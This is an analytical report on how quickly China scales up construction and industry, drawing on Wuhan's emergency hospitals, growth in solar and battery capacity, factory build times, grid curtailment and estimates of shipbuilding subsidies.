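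Most of Wuhan's extra beds came from buildings that already existed. The number of beds for severe cases rose from about 1,000 to more than 9,100, according to *Fighting Covid-19* (China's State Council Information Office, 2020). The two new hospitals supplied about 30% of that increase, and the rest came from hospitals that the city expanded, remodeled or reassigned. Wuhan also turned 16 stadiums, exhibition centers and similar buildings into treatment centers with about 14,000 beds for mild cases. These centers provided about 63% of the roughly 22,000 beds the city added, and the new hospitals provided about 11%.

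The halls were also much faster to prepare. *Fangcang shelter hospitals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that workers converted the first three in 29 hours, providing 4,000 beds. In Zhao and He's data, 78 workers fitted out the Wuhan Sports Center with 1,100 beds in a day. But a bed in a hall could not replace one at Leishenshan, because the halls generally took only patients under 65 who could walk and look after themselves.

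London's Nightingale hospital opened with 500 beds after nine days of work. Its builders fitted it into an existing building, so Wuhan's converted halls are a closer comparison than Leishenshan. Wuhan converted its halls much faster, but London's hospital was meant for intensive care, which needs far more equipment per bed. The comparison is little evidence of how quickly Britain could have built a hospital on an empty site.

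Raymond Pan, an architect who has designed a hospital in China, thinks the United States could in theory build as fast but would not, partly because its inspections are stricter (Michigan Public's *PHOTOS*). Pan also worried that chemicals from the hurried underground works might leak into the soil. At Huoshenshan, at least, treated wastewater generally met legal limits in February 2020, according to He and colleagues.

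### A hundred sites at once

A surge shows how fast a state can redirect existing resources to one place, but not how fast it could do so everywhere, because each additional site competes for the same people and supplies. Multiplying Leishenshan's needs by 100 gives a rough idea of the problem.

| Resource | One Leishenshan | One hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Ward units | 3,300 | 330,000 |
| Construction workers (February 4) | 7,906 | about 791,000 |
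| Supervisors (February 4) | 1,025 | about 103,000 |
| Machines (February 4) | 1,491 | about 149,000 |
| Medical staff at peak | 3,214 | about 321,000 |

Medical staff would probably run out first. China sent 42,600 medical workers from other provinces and the armed forces to all of Hubei, enough to staff 13 hospitals like Leishenshan. China has tens of millions of construction workers, which would probably be enough, but a contractor could no longer borrow 1,400 of them from five sites across town if those sites were also urgent. Experienced supervisors would be harder to find than laborers. Once the finished rooms ran out, the pace of construction would depend on how fast factories could make more.

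China built many emergency hospitals in 2020. *Country Parks as Sites of Emergency Medical Facility* counts 39 on the Xiaotangshan model. Cities could use their own crews, so they competed less for workers, but several projects were much slower than Wuhan's. In Zhao and He's data, Shanghai took 22 days to build a facility with 200 beds, and Guiyang took 20 days for 404. Beijing took 53 days to rebuild Xiaotangshan with 1,600 beds, even though it had the original site and 5,000 workers. These cities had fewer patients waiting, so they may have been slower partly because the need was less urgent. Still, forecasters should not treat Wuhan's pace as normal, even for the same type of building.

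Xiang, Bu and colleagues argue in *Reconsidering adaptive industrialized construction in Chinese rural areas* that Leishenshan's methods would be hard to repeat in the countryside, which often lacks the necessary technology and infrastructure.

### Could a precision factory go up this way?

A state could probably put up a simple factory shell in a few weeks if it had a level site and steel parts in stock. Builders can also install some technically demanding systems quickly. Within the same 12 days, Leishenshan's builders installed ventilation that kept the isolation wards at lower air pressure than the surrounding areas so that contaminated air would not escape.

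A factory for batteries or robot parts would be harder to build. Many production machines are heavy and sensitive to vibration, so they need stronger foundations than a parking lot provides. They may also need far more power than a local grid can spare. Even in China, such factories take months to build.

The machines would cause a longer delay. Wuhan's hospitals used beds, scanners and ventilators that manufacturers already knew how to make, and the hospitals' doctors and nurses had years of training. A new production line often needs custom equipment, which suppliers build only after receiving the order, and the line then takes time to ramp up. Adding 10,000 construction workers would do little to shorten either step.

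Converting a factory could be much faster than building a new one, just as converting a stadium was faster than building Leishenshan. Conversion would work best if the new product could be made with most of the same machines and workers. The speed of an industrial surge would then depend more on which factories China already has and what else they could make than on how fast it can build new ones.

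## Compound growth in solar panels and batteries

China's installed solar capacity grew about 40,000-fold between 2009 and 2025, according to the official statistics in Yicai Global's *China’s Solar Power Capacity Soars 40,000-Fold in 16 Years* (2026). That is just over 15 doublings, or one about every 12 and a half months. The high-speed rail network took about 17 months to double even in its fastest period.

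Solar started from almost nothing, which explains part of the difference. Capacity reached 1,200 gigawatts (GW) in 2025, so it must have been about 0.03 GW in 2009, the size of one small solar farm. But solar and batteries both kept growing quickly long after they stopped being small. Firms make both in factories that they can build in a year or so and then copy.

### From European subsidies to a home market

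Chinese solar companies grew by selling to Europe. Germany guaranteed a high fixed price for solar electricity from 2000 and raised it in 2004, and Spain later offered similar terms. China had almost no domestic market, so firms such as Suntech, founded in Wuxi in 2001, exported nearly everything they made. European electricity customers therefore paid for much of the early growth of China's solar factories, while Chinese cities helped with land and loans.

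The factories could soon make more panels than their customers would buy. European governments cut their support for solar power after the financial crisis, the United States imposed duties on Chinese solar cells in 2012, and the European Union imposed its own in 2013. Suntech defaulted on its bonds in March 2013, and its main Chinese subsidiary entered bankruptcy.

Beijing rescued the industry by creating demand at home. It had subsidized demonstration projects since 2009 and had set a national fixed price for solar power in 2011. In July 2013 the State Council raised its target for 2015 to 35 GW, about five times the capacity the country had at the end of 2012. Installations roughly tripled in 2013. The factories already existed and were short of orders, so the jump came more from using spare manufacturing capacity than from building new plants.

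The table shows how much solar capacity China added each year. The figures for 2010 to 2013 are rounded estimates, and the later ones are official. The 2022 figure is consistent with the growth rate that *National Survey Report of PV Power Applications in China 2023* (Lyu, Xu and Dai, 2025) gives for 2023. TaiyangNews' *China Exited 2024 With Over 277 GW New Installed Solar PV Capacity* gives the totals for 2023 and 2024, and pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) gives the total for 2025.

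| Year | Solar added (GW) | Year | Solar added (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.5 | 2018 | 44.3 |
| 2011 | 2.5 | 2019 | 30.1 |
| 2012 | 3.5 | 2020 | 48.2 |
| 2013 | 11 | 2021 | 54.9 |
| 2014 | 10.6 | 2022 | 87.4 |
| 2015 | 15.1 | 2023 | 216.9 |
| 2016 | 34.5 | 2024 | 277.2 |
| 2017 | 53.1 | 2025 | 315.1 |

Growth was much less steady than the long-run average suggests:

| Period | Doubling time of yearly additions (years) | Doubling time of the stock (years) |
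|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2013–2017 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 2017–2021 | almost no growth | 3.2 |
| 2021–2023 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2023–2025 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

Yearly solar additions stalled between 2017 and 2021, even though total capacity more than doubled. Policy caused most of the stall. In May 2018 Beijing stopped approving new subsidized solar farms and cut the fixed price for other projects. A year later it introduced a stricter and less generous support program. China added only 16 GW in the first nine months of 2019, 54% less than a year earlier, according to Caixin Global's *China Solar Power Dims Under Reduced State Support* (2019). The National Energy Administration (NEA), which regulates the power industry, had predicted 40 to 45 GW for the whole year. China installed 30 GW that year and did not beat its 2017 record until 2021.

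### AC and DC gigawatts

Published figures for China's 2025 solar additions include 315 GW, 378 GW and 415 GW. They differ mostly because the same solar farms can be measured in two ways. Panels produce direct current (DC), which an inverter turns into the alternating current (AC) that the grid carries. Because panels rarely reach their rated output, developers usually connect more panels than the inverter could handle at full power. A solar farm with 120 megawatts (MW) of panels and 100 MW of inverters counts as 120 MW in DC terms and 100 MW in AC terms.

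The NEA's 315 GW is an AC figure. The think tank Ember converts it to 378 GW in DC, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV installations reached 647GW in 2025* (2026), so Ember assumes about 1.2 watts of panels per watt of inverter capacity.

*Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026), from IEA PVPS, a solar research program linked to the International Energy Agency (IEA), instead gives a 2025 DC total of at least 350 GW and possibly 415 GW. The total is uncertain mainly because Chinese statistics do not show how many panels large solar farms connect to each inverter.

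Mixing DC and AC figures can make growth look larger or smaller than it was. The IEA PVPS figure for 2023, in DC, and the official figure for 2024, in AC, are both 277 GW. Comparing them would suggest that the market did not grow, when it grew by more than a quarter on either measure.

### The 2025 rush and the 2026 slump

In 2020 China promised to have at least 1,200 GW of wind and solar power by 2030. It met that target in 2024, ending the year with 887 GW of solar and about 520 GW of wind. According to Climate Action Tracker's *Wind and Solar benchmarks for a 1.5°C world*, a Chinese government-affiliated think tank had forecast 1,025 GW of solar for 2030. China passed that level in 2025.

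Guaranteed prices did much to drive this growth. Until June 2025, a new solar farm could get a contract of 15 to 20 years at the local benchmark price for coal power, which gave investors very good returns, according to IEA's *Renewable electricity* (2025). In February 2025 the government announced that later projects would have to bid for contracts instead. Under these "contracts for difference", a generator sells its power on the market, receives a top-up when the market price is below an agreed level, and pays back the difference when it is above. Only a limited amount of new capacity gets one of these contracts, and other projects have to find their own buyers.

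Developers hurried to finish under the old rules. Patel (2026), in *Chart*, found from official data that they added 45 GW of solar in April 2025 and 93 GW in May, then only 14 GW in June. May's total was almost five times that of May 2024, and about 63% of 2025's additions came in the first five months. Official statistics count a plant when it connects to the grid, so the May figure includes many projects that were well under way before that month.

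The slump continued into 2026. China added 110.83 GW in the first nine months, down from 240.27 GW a year earlier, according to *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026). It added 12.86 GW in October, according to *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026), slightly more than in October 2025. The ten-month total was about 124 GW, roughly half that of the same period in 2025.

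China's total solar capacity reached 1,330 GW at the end of October, up 16.3% in a year, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). At that rate, capacity would double in 4.6 years.

Chinese factories could still make panels. Patel reports that exports of solar cells, measured by weight, were 60% higher in April 2026 than a year before, as a conflict between Iran and the United States pushed up energy prices. Patel also quotes a LinkedIn post by the analyst David Fishman, who wrote that the real difficulty at home was financing, because developers and banks were still working out how to fund projects without a guaranteed income. The 2019 slump also followed a cut in support and was almost exactly as deep. In both cases, the pace of installation seems to have depended more on the government's payment rules than on construction.

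Forecasts of China's solar installations were too low for 2025, and some for 2026 now look too high. The China Photovoltaic Industry Association began 2025 expecting 215 to 255 GW and raised this to 270 to 300 GW in July, which was still too low. For 2026, Bernreuter Research's *Hidden positive trend behind the weak solar demand in China* (2026) called more than 270 GW realistic in April, but the firm's *Solar demand in China slightly recovers after slump in spring* (2026) forecast only about 220 GW in July. If installations in November and December match those of a year earlier, the 2026 total will be about 186 GW. That is near the bottom of the 180 to 240 GW range the industry association gave in February, according to PV Tech's *China to add 180-240GW of new solar PV capacity in 2026* (2026).

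The longer outlook is also weaker. The IEA cut its forecast for Chinese renewable power by 5% in 2025 and by 13% in November 2026 (Kizhakedath, 2026, *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent*). The official target for 2035 is 3,600 GW of wind and solar. China had about 2,040 GW at the end of October 2026, so it could reach the target by adding 170 GW a year, well under half of what it added in 2025. Given what happened to the 2030 target, the 2035 target is better read as a minimum than as a forecast.

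### Batteries for cars and the grid

Battery makers could rely on a home market earlier than solar firms could. In 2009 the central government started a pilot program to put electric buses, taxis and other public vehicles on the road, aiming for 1,000 in each participating city, but many cities fell short. In 2010 the government began subsidizing private buyers in a few cities, paying up to 60,000 yuan for a fully electric car, and it later extended the subsidies nationwide.

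The subsidies also became a way to choose suppliers. In 2015 the industry ministry began publishing a list of approved battery makers, and carmakers needed a listed battery to qualify for the subsidy. The list grew to 57 companies, all of them Chinese. LG and Samsung SDI of South Korea had just opened large battery plants in China, but the list effectively shut their cells out of the subsidized market. The ministry scrapped the list in 2019, and national purchase subsidies ended in 2022.

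The main beneficiaries were CATL and BYD. BYD began making phone batteries in 1995 and bought a carmaker in 2003 so it could put its batteries in its own vehicles. CATL's founders came from ATL, another phone battery company, and started CATL in 2011 to make batteries for vehicles. By 2017 CATL was the world's largest maker of electric car batteries. In 2024 the two firms together supplied more than half the world market.

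China took eight years to go from its first vehicle pilots to having a world leader, and its firms already had experience making phone batteries. The approved list probably helped by giving Chinese firms several years of protected orders while they improved. But the list cannot have been enough on its own, because most of the 57 companies on it never became large producers.

The industry ministry put China's output of lithium-ion batteries at 324 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 2021 and 1,170 GWh in 2024, which gives a doubling time of 1.6 years. Output more than doubled in 2022, then grew by about a quarter in each of the next two years, a pace at which it doubles roughly every three years.

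Grid batteries have grown faster. The table gives the stock of what Chinese statistics call "new energy storage", mostly lithium-ion batteries. The last figure is from REN21's *2026 China Case Study* (2026), and the earlier ones are from the NEA.

| End of year | Stock of new energy storage (GW) | Doubling time over the past year (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8.7 | |
| 2023 | 31.4 | 0.5 |
| 2024 | 73.8 | 0.8 |
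| 2025 | 136 | 1.1 |

Here too, policy created the first large market. Many provinces refused to connect new wind and solar farms unless the developer also installed storage. Beijing ended that requirement in the same reform that ended guaranteed solar prices, but storage installations did not slump afterwards as solar installations did. Lower battery prices and the chance to profit from changes in electricity prices during the day may have sustained demand without the mandate.

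Foreign demand was still rising in 2026. *China's CO2 climbs 2% in early 2026* (Myllyvirta, 2026) reports that China's exports of solar equipment, batteries and electric vehicles were worth 56% more in the first quarter than a year earlier. Some exporters had brought shipments forward to beat a change in tax rebates at the end of March, but the value was still up 38% in April.

### How long a factory takes

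Making a solar panel takes several kinds of factory. The first makes polysilicon, the purified silicon that other plants melt and slice into wafers. Cell factories turn the wafers into cells that generate electricity, and module factories wire the cells together and seal them behind glass.

Even experienced Chinese firms usually need a year or more to build a polysilicon plant, which is a chemical works with reactors, distillation columns and a very large power supply. A module factory mostly assembles bought parts and can be running in about six months. Build times for cell factories generally fall in between.

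Even the slowest of these steps, building a polysilicon plant, can take only about 18 months from agreement to full output. Daqo agreed with the city of Baotou in December 2021 to build a plant for 100,000 metric tons a year, made its first polysilicon there in April 2023 and reached full output two months later. The company had been making polysilicon in Xinjiang for more than a decade, so its engineers already knew the process.

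In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories in general usually take ten to 12 months to build in China, and six to nine at best, assuming enormous demand and unlimited money. They estimate two years or more in most Western countries. These figures include installing the production line and getting it to run properly, which is harder than constructing the building.

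Their main example is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which went from ground-breaking to trial production in eight months. That is only the construction time. Tesla signed its agreement with the city in July 2018, six months before breaking ground, so the first trial cars came about 14 months after the agreement. Tesla also already knew how to make these cars, having spent much of 2017 and 2018 struggling to get the same model into mass production in California.

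Converting existing buildings seems to have saved Wuhan a lot of time in adding emergency beds, but Denain and Rivière find much less benefit for Chinese factories. Carmakers in the United States can refit an existing assembly plant in six to ten months, which is far quicker than building a new one there but no quicker than building the fastest new factories in China. In a forecast, spare buildings in China are therefore less valuable than spare machines or trained workers.

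CATL's plants give a better comparison between countries because the same company built them. CATL announced its first European factory, near Erfurt in Germany, in July 2018, broke ground in October 2019 and made the first cells there in December 2022. Construction alone took 38 months, as long as it took to build the entire railway from Beijing to Shanghai. CATL announced a factory in Yibin, in Sichuan province, in September 2019 and started production there in mid-2021.

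| CATL factory | Announcement | First cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erfurt, Germany | July 2018 | December 2022 | 53 months |
| Yibin, China | September 2019 | Mid-2021 | About 21 months |

The German plant took two and a half times as long, even though the Chinese one was larger. The pandemic disrupted both projects, but it was probably harder for CATL to get Chinese engineers and equipment to Germany than to Sichuan. Erfurt was also CATL's first factory abroad, and the company had to learn German permitting rules and train workers who were new to the job. But inexperience cannot fully explain the delay, because CATL's next European project was also slow. The company announced a factory in Debrecen, Hungary, in August 2022 and was still not making cells there three years later.

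The comparison suggests that much of China's speed comes from local conditions rather than from the firm. In Sichuan, CATL could call on contractors who had built similar plants, equipment makers a short flight away, and officials who wanted the factory open as soon as possible. It could take its designs and money to Germany, but not its local contractors, nearby suppliers or the support of Sichuan's officials.

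Scaling up production can be the most dangerous stage for a battery maker. The electrodes in a cell are thin coated sheets, and small flaws in the coating can ruin a whole batch. The Swedish company Northvolt made its first cell in December 2021 but was still producing only a small fraction of its planned output when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Northvolt had bought much of its equipment from Asia, so having the right machines is not enough. CATL and BYD had thousands of engineers who had already started up similar lines, and they could send some of them to each new plant.

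### Why small products grow faster than large works

Unlike a railway, which earns almost nothing until crews finish most of it, a battery factory can sell cells from its first production line while workers install the second, and the income can help pay for the third. The time it takes to build one production line then limits how fast the industry can grow.

Suppose every finished factory attracts enough money to build one more. If a factory takes one year to build, one factory becomes 64 after six years, but if it takes three years, one becomes only four. Faster construction also lets engineers correct mistakes sooner, because they don't have to wait as long to try a new design in the next factory.

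Small products also let more firms take part. Only a government or a very large company can pay for a high-speed railway, but hundreds of Chinese firms could afford a module production line. They could order standard machines from the same suppliers and build at the same time without anyone coordinating them, and one firm's failure didn't stop the others.

China's two main ways of storing electricity allow a rough test of this explanation. Pumped storage plants push water uphill when power is plentiful and let it run back through turbines later. Each one needs reservoirs and tunnels designed for a particular mountain. REN21 reports that China had 66 GW of pumped storage in 2025 and was on track for 120 GW in 2030, which implies a doubling time of nearly six years. Batteries were doubling in 1.1 years. They already had the larger stock at the start of 2025, so they were not growing faster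 merely because they were starting from a small base. (Pumped storage can usually run for more hours at full power, so a gigawatt of it stores more energy.)

Long-distance power lines have also grown more slowly than the solar capacity they serve. China's network of ultra-high-voltage lines, which carry electricity from the west of the country to cities in the east, grew from 640 km in 2009 to more than 62,000 km in 2025. That is exceptionally fast for a large construction project, but the network doubled in length every 2.4 years on average, while solar capacity doubled about every year over the same period.

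An industry that makes small products can still depend on a few large plants. In 2021 Chinese developers wanted more panels than polysilicon makers could supply, and prices rose. Monthly solar installations fell from 4.93 GW in July to 3.51 GW in September, though the total for the year to date was still well above 2020's, according to pv magazine's *China PV Industry Brief* (2021). Firms could have added module lines within months, but the lines would have been useless without more silicon. Once large new polysilicon plants opened, panels became much cheaper, and installations rose by almost 150% in 2023.

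Anyone who uses solar to predict the growth of another product should therefore look for the plant in that product's supply chain that takes longest to build. If factories for one essential part take three years to build, the industry will not grow quickly for long, even if assembly lines take only six months. Existing stocks and spare capacity can hide the problem at first, as they did in solar until 2021.

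### From installed capacity to usable power

China's solar capacity overtook its coal capacity in July 2026, at 1,286 GW against 1,285 GW. Coal still supplies far more electricity, because coal plants can run at night and in bad weather. In 2023, solar made up about a fifth of China's generating capacity but, according to Lyu and colleagues, met only 6% of its electricity demand.

The gap between capacity and output has since widened. Myllyvirta found that in the first quarter of 2026, China had 33% more solar capacity than a year earlier but generated only 18% more solar power. Wind capacity grew 23%, but wind generation grew just 1%. Poor weather explained about half of the fall in output per unit of capacity for wind and a quarter for solar. Myllyvirta attributes the rest to curtailment, in which grid operators turn away power they could have used or sent elsewhere.

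Nobody knows exactly how much power China loses this way. The NEA reported that 8.6% of solar output and 9.1% of wind output went to waste in the first half of 2026 (Tuoi Tre News, *China leads wave of clean power wastage as grids globally hit limits*, 2026). Both rates are just under the official ceiling, which the government raised from 5% to 10% in 2024 (Zimová, *Renewable curtailment*, 2026).

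Global Energy Monitor and the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) put the loss at 26.1%, about three times the official rate. They estimate the lost electricity at 360 terawatt-hours in six months, up 49% from a year earlier. That equals about 83 GW running day and night and exceeded the growth in China's electricity demand over the period, according to CREA's *China wasted enough wind and solar to cover all new power demand* (2026).

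The official curtailment figures are almost certainly too low, because they leave out power lost for reasons such as the terms of a plant's grid connection or its trades on the electricity market. The outside estimate could be too high. Myllyvirta, CREA's lead analyst, calculates how much power China's wind and solar plants should have produced in the actual weather and treats the shortfall as curtailment. If newer panels are dirtier or worse positioned than he assumes, he would count some of that loss as curtailment too. Millions of panels are now on roofs, where owners cannot always choose the best angle. Homes and businesses accounted for 48% of the solar capacity added in 2025, according to IEA PVPS.

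Researchers also disagree about the cause. Analysts quoted by Tuoi Tre News blame a shortage of transmission lines and contracts that protect coal plants, and one of them expects the problem to last the rest of the decade. Myllyvirta mostly blames the way China runs its grid. Coal plants sell much of their power under long contracts for fixed amounts, so they have little reason to cut output when solar generation rises. Provinces mostly arrange trade with each other a year ahead, which makes it hard to send a sudden surplus to a neighboring province. One modeling study of 2023 found that flexible operation would have nearly eliminated the need for curtailment.

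The answer affects how quickly China could power many new factories. If Myllyvirta is right, officials could free up a good deal of electricity by changing contracts and trading rules, without building anything. If the lines are the main problem, China will have to complete large construction projects first, or build the factories in the northern and western provinces where much of the power is wasted.

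The rules have been slow to change. Coal plants were still expected to sign annual contracts in 2026 for 60% to 70% of the electricity they had delivered the year before, according to Global Energy Monitor (2026). China also opened 30 GW of new coal plants in the first half of 2026, 43% more than in the same period of 2025, and their owners will want contracts too.

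## Subsidized expansion and military use of shipyards

Chinese shipyards delivered 3 to 4 million deadweight tons (dwt) of ships a year at the start of the century and 76.7 million in 2011. Then almost half the yards stopped working, and by 2018 output had fallen by more than half. Output is now growing quickly again, partly at yards that had stood empty for years. None of China's other large building programs has recovered from so deep a bust. Some of the yards also build warships, so the industry is the best available test of how far China could convert civilian factories to military use.

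### Three measures of the same ships

Deadweight tonnage is the weight a ship can carry, and gross tonnage measures its enclosed volume. Compensated gross tonnage (CGT) adjusts gross tonnage for the work needed to build the ship. A bulk carrier is a large, simple steel hull, so its CGT is much lower than its deadweight tonnage. A cruise ship carries little weight but takes a lot of work to build, so its CGT is higher than its deadweight tonnage.

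China's share of world shipbuilding output in 2025 was 56.1% by deadweight tonnage and 50.3% by compensated gross tons, according to the industry ministry's *2025 年船舶工业经济运行报告* (MIIT 2026). *Charting a New Course* (Funaiole 2026), testimony to the US Congress, puts the share at less than 5% in 2000 and more than 53% in 2025, probably in gross tons.

The table uses deadweight tons throughout. The early share comes from the University of Greenwich, the 2006 figures from Marine Link's *China Shipbuilding Wave Continues to Rise* (2007), and the 2011 output from Eshiptrading's *China* (2012). Most of the rest are official Chinese figures.

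| Year | Output (million dwt) | Share of world output by dwt |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | 3–4 a year | about 6% |
| 2006 | 14.5 | 19% |
| 2008 | 28.8 | 23% |
| 2010 | 65.6 | 43.6% |
| 2011 | 76.7 | about 40% (first half) |
| 2018 | 34.6 | about 43% |
| 2022 | 37.9 | about 47% |
| 2025 | 53.7 | 56.1% |
| January–September 2026 | 58.1 | 63.6% |

Official Chinese figures run somewhat higher than foreign ones. *Chinese Occupy 40% of Newbuilds* (Asiasis, 2011) reports that the British data firm Clarksons gave China 41% of 150.6 million deadweight tons in 2010, or about 62 million. MLIT, Japan's transport ministry, put China's share of gross tonnage that year at 38%.

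Chinese shipyards' output in 2025 was still 30% below the 2011 peak in deadweight tons. In compensated gross tons (CGT), which adjust for the work needed to build each type of ship, it was 23.01 million, just above the 2011 record of 22.86 million. The yards therefore did about as much shipbuilding work in 2025 as in 2011, but on more complicated ships.

| Phase | Output (million dwt) | Doubling time of yearly output (years) |
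|---|---|---|
| Expansion, 2005–2011 | 12 to 76.7 | 2.2 |
| Bust, 2011–2018 | 76.7 to 34.6 | none (output halved in about 6) |
| Early recovery, 2018–2022 | 34.6 to 37.9 | almost no growth |
| Recovery, 2022–2025 | 37.9 to 53.7 | 6.0 |
| First nine months of 2026 against 2025 | 38.5 to 58.1 | 1.7 |

The starting figure for 2005 is from Marine Link's *China Ranked 3rd with 12 Million DWT in 2005* (2006).

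### Growth beyond the plan

In 2002 Premier Zhu Rongji told one of the two large state shipbuilders that China hoped to become the world's largest shipbuilding country by 2015. A 2003 national plan proposed three shipbuilding regions along the coast. In 2006 the government set targets of 15 million deadweight tons a year by 2010 and 22 million by 2015.

Those targets were very low. The yards nearly reached the 2010 figure in 2006, the year the government set it, and in 2010 they delivered more than four times that figure. China became the largest shipbuilder by deadweight that year, eight years after Zhu's remark and five years ahead of schedule.

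The extra growth came from a worldwide shipping boom and from the provinces. Twelve provinces named shipbuilding a pillar or strategic industry in their plans for 2006 to 2010, and Jiangsu set up dedicated banks to lend to shipyards. In the boom years investors opened more than 30 new Chinese yards a year, compared with one or two a year in Japan and in South Korea. In 2007 the industry's association calculated that capacity would pass 40 million dwt by 2010 if investors finished all the yards they had planned. Press reports were already warning that the industry might be overextended.

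### The bust and the reopened yards

Ship prices peaked in 2008 and collapsed in the financial crisis, but output kept rising for three more years because yards were still filling orders from the boom. In 2011, the record year for deliveries, new orders fell by 51.9%.

The Chinese government stopped accepting applications for new shipyards in 2009, though it let investors finish projects it had already approved. In its shipbuilding plan for 2011–2015, it acknowledged that the world had too many ships and too much capacity to build them. It called for mergers and aimed to have the ten largest firms produce at least 70% of national output. From 2014 it published a "White List" of yards that would get priority for subsidies and bank loans.

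The number of active Chinese yards fell by almost half between 2009 and 2020. Those that failed included a large yard in Dalian owned by the South Korean group STX, and Rongsheng, once China's largest private shipbuilder. China's share of world output barely changed because foreign yards were shrinking too.

Many of the docks remained after the companies that owned them failed. Hengli, a petrochemical group, bought the Dalian site in 2022 and started building ships there the next year. In January 2026 it planned to invest another 13.5 billion yuan in shipbuilding capacity, according to *China Dominates as Global Shipbuilding Orderbook Hits Record* (Zou, 2026). Caixin reported in February 2026 that what was once the country's largest private yard was also being revived. A buyer of such a site skips most of the lead time because the land, docks and deep-water access are already there, but still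 has to hire workers and find customers.

Chinese yards now have plenty of customers. They took orders for 175.29 million dwt in the first nine months of 2026, up 163.2% from a year earlier, according to Global Times' *GT Voice* (2026). They completed 58.05 million dwt in the same period, up 50.7%, and the Chinese shipbuilders' association puts their share of world completions at 63.6%. At that pace, output for the full year would slightly exceed the 2011 record.

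Chinese shipyards are scheduled to grow much faster. *China Tightens Grip on Global Shipbuilding as Order Book Hits Near-Record High* (Schuler, 2026) cites an analysis by the shipowners' association BIMCO showing that they are due to deliver 44 million CGT in 2028, up from 22.7 million in 2025. Meeting that schedule would nearly double output in about three years, which is still slower growth than in the 2000s. Some deliveries will probably be late, because the 2028 total is almost twice the most that Chinese yards have ever built in a year.

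### What the subsidies bought

The most thorough study of the boom is Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur's *Industrial Policy Implementation* (2025). Nobody outside the Chinese government has a full record of its subsidies to shipbuilders, so the three economists inferred them from how the yards behaved.

The study combines Clarksons' quarterly data on every yard's orders, deliveries and backlog, from 1998 to early 2014, with the accounts that Chinese firms file with the national statistics bureau. The data cover 266 yards in China, 108 in Japan and 46 in South Korea, and the three main types of merchant ship: bulk carriers, tankers and container ships.

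In their model, each yard decides every quarter how much to build, whether to stay in business and how much to invest. Outside investors decide whether to open new yards. A yard that maximizes profit keeps adding output until the last ton brings in as much as it costs:

P + q × ∂P/∂q = MC(q)

Here P is the price per CGT, q is the yard's output, and MC is the cost of one more ton. The negative term ∂P/∂q is the change in the market price when the yard builds one more ton. The economists knew prices and output and estimated how buyers respond to price, so they could work out each yard's costs.

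Chinese yards built more after 2006 than their earlier costs would have justified at market prices. The model attributes the extra output to a drop in costs, which it treats as a subsidy. The estimated subsidy is 2,100 yuan per compensated gross ton (CGT) in 2006–2008, or 14% to 18% of the average ship price, and 1,220 yuan per CGT from 2009.

By the same reasoning, an investor should open a new yard only if its expected lifetime profit exceeds the cost of entry. So many investors opened yards between 2006 and 2008 that, according to the model, the government must have been covering a large share of the entry cost, from 51% in Liaoning to 64% in Jiangsu. Its share of the cost of investment at existing yards rose from 27% to 46% after 2009.

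The table gives the totals for 2006 to 2013, discounted and in year-2000 yuan. The last column shows the long-run gain in shipbuilders' profit per 100 yuan of subsidy when the economists simulated each type of subsidy separately.

| Subsidy | Examples | Total (billion yuan) | Profit gained per 100 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Cheap coastal land, faster licensing | 431 | 32 |
| Production | Cheap steel, export credit, loans to ship buyers | 156 | 50 |
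| Investment | Cheap long-term loans, tax breaks | 37 | 74 |
| All three together | | 624 ($91 billion) | 18 |

The support was equal to almost half of the industry's revenue over the period. In the model, 143 firms entered with the subsidies, compared with 64 without them, and investment was 80 billion yuan instead of 33 billion. China's share of the world market, measured in CGT, rose to 42%, when it would otherwise have been 29%.

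Only 30% of China's extra output added to the world total, though. The other 70% replaced ships that Japanese and South Korean yards would have built. This matters for forecasting because a country can raise its market share very quickly by taking customers from others, even if the world gains little capacity.

The policy did badly as an investment in shipbuilding, with shipbuilders gaining only 18 yuan in profit for every 100 yuan of support. The entry subsidies mostly attracted small, inefficient firms, and the extra yards then competed for the same orders. The timing made returns worse because the government spent about 90% of the money during the boom, when resources were scarce and expansion cost the most. The economists estimate that production and investment subsidies would have returned 70% if the government had paid them during the slump, compared with 38% during the boom.

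Limiting production and investment subsidies after 2013 to the 56 most profitable yards would have returned 71%, about twice as much as subsidizing every yard. The government's actual White List included only 31 of those yards and favored state-owned firms.

The policy looks better by other standards. Production and investment subsidies each raised the industry's revenue by about 1.5 yuan per yuan spent, and officials had targets for output, not profit. More ships also made shipping cheaper, and the economists calculate that the subsidies raised China's trade by about $144 billion a year, while costing an average of $11.3 billion. But the $144 billion is the value of the extra goods traded, and the benefit to China would be much smaller.

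The study's main weakness is that it could count anything else that made Chinese yards cheaper after 2006 as a subsidy. The economists checked this by comparing Chinese yards with Japanese and South Korean ones and found similar results. The entry figure, more than two-thirds of the total, is harder to check because it depends on what investors expected a new yard to earn. It also includes faster licensing, which may have cost the government almost nothing, so the $91 billion is not the amount of cash Beijing paid out.

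The study also found no sign that Chinese yards' costs fell as they built more ships. Bulk carriers and tankers are mature products, so the yards had little left to learn. Experience may help more with complex ships. MIIT reports that work on China's second large cruise ship has been 20% more efficient than on the first. Forecasters who expect costs to fall steeply with experience should check whether the product is new to the people making it.

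### A much smaller estimate

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, counts only $21.3 billion in subsidies to Chinese shipbuilding firms from 2010 to 2024, about 2.5% of their revenue. That averages $1.4 billion a year, an eighth of the annual figure from Barwick and colleagues.

The two estimates cover different years and different kinds of help. The OECD counts grants, income tax breaks and cheap loans, but not cheap land or faster licensing. Its estimate also starts after the boom. If 10% of the $91 billion was spent between 2009 and 2013, as Barwick and colleagues estimate, that is about $1.8 billion a year, close to the OECD's figure. So the gap comes mostly from 2006 to 2008 and the entry subsidies of those years.

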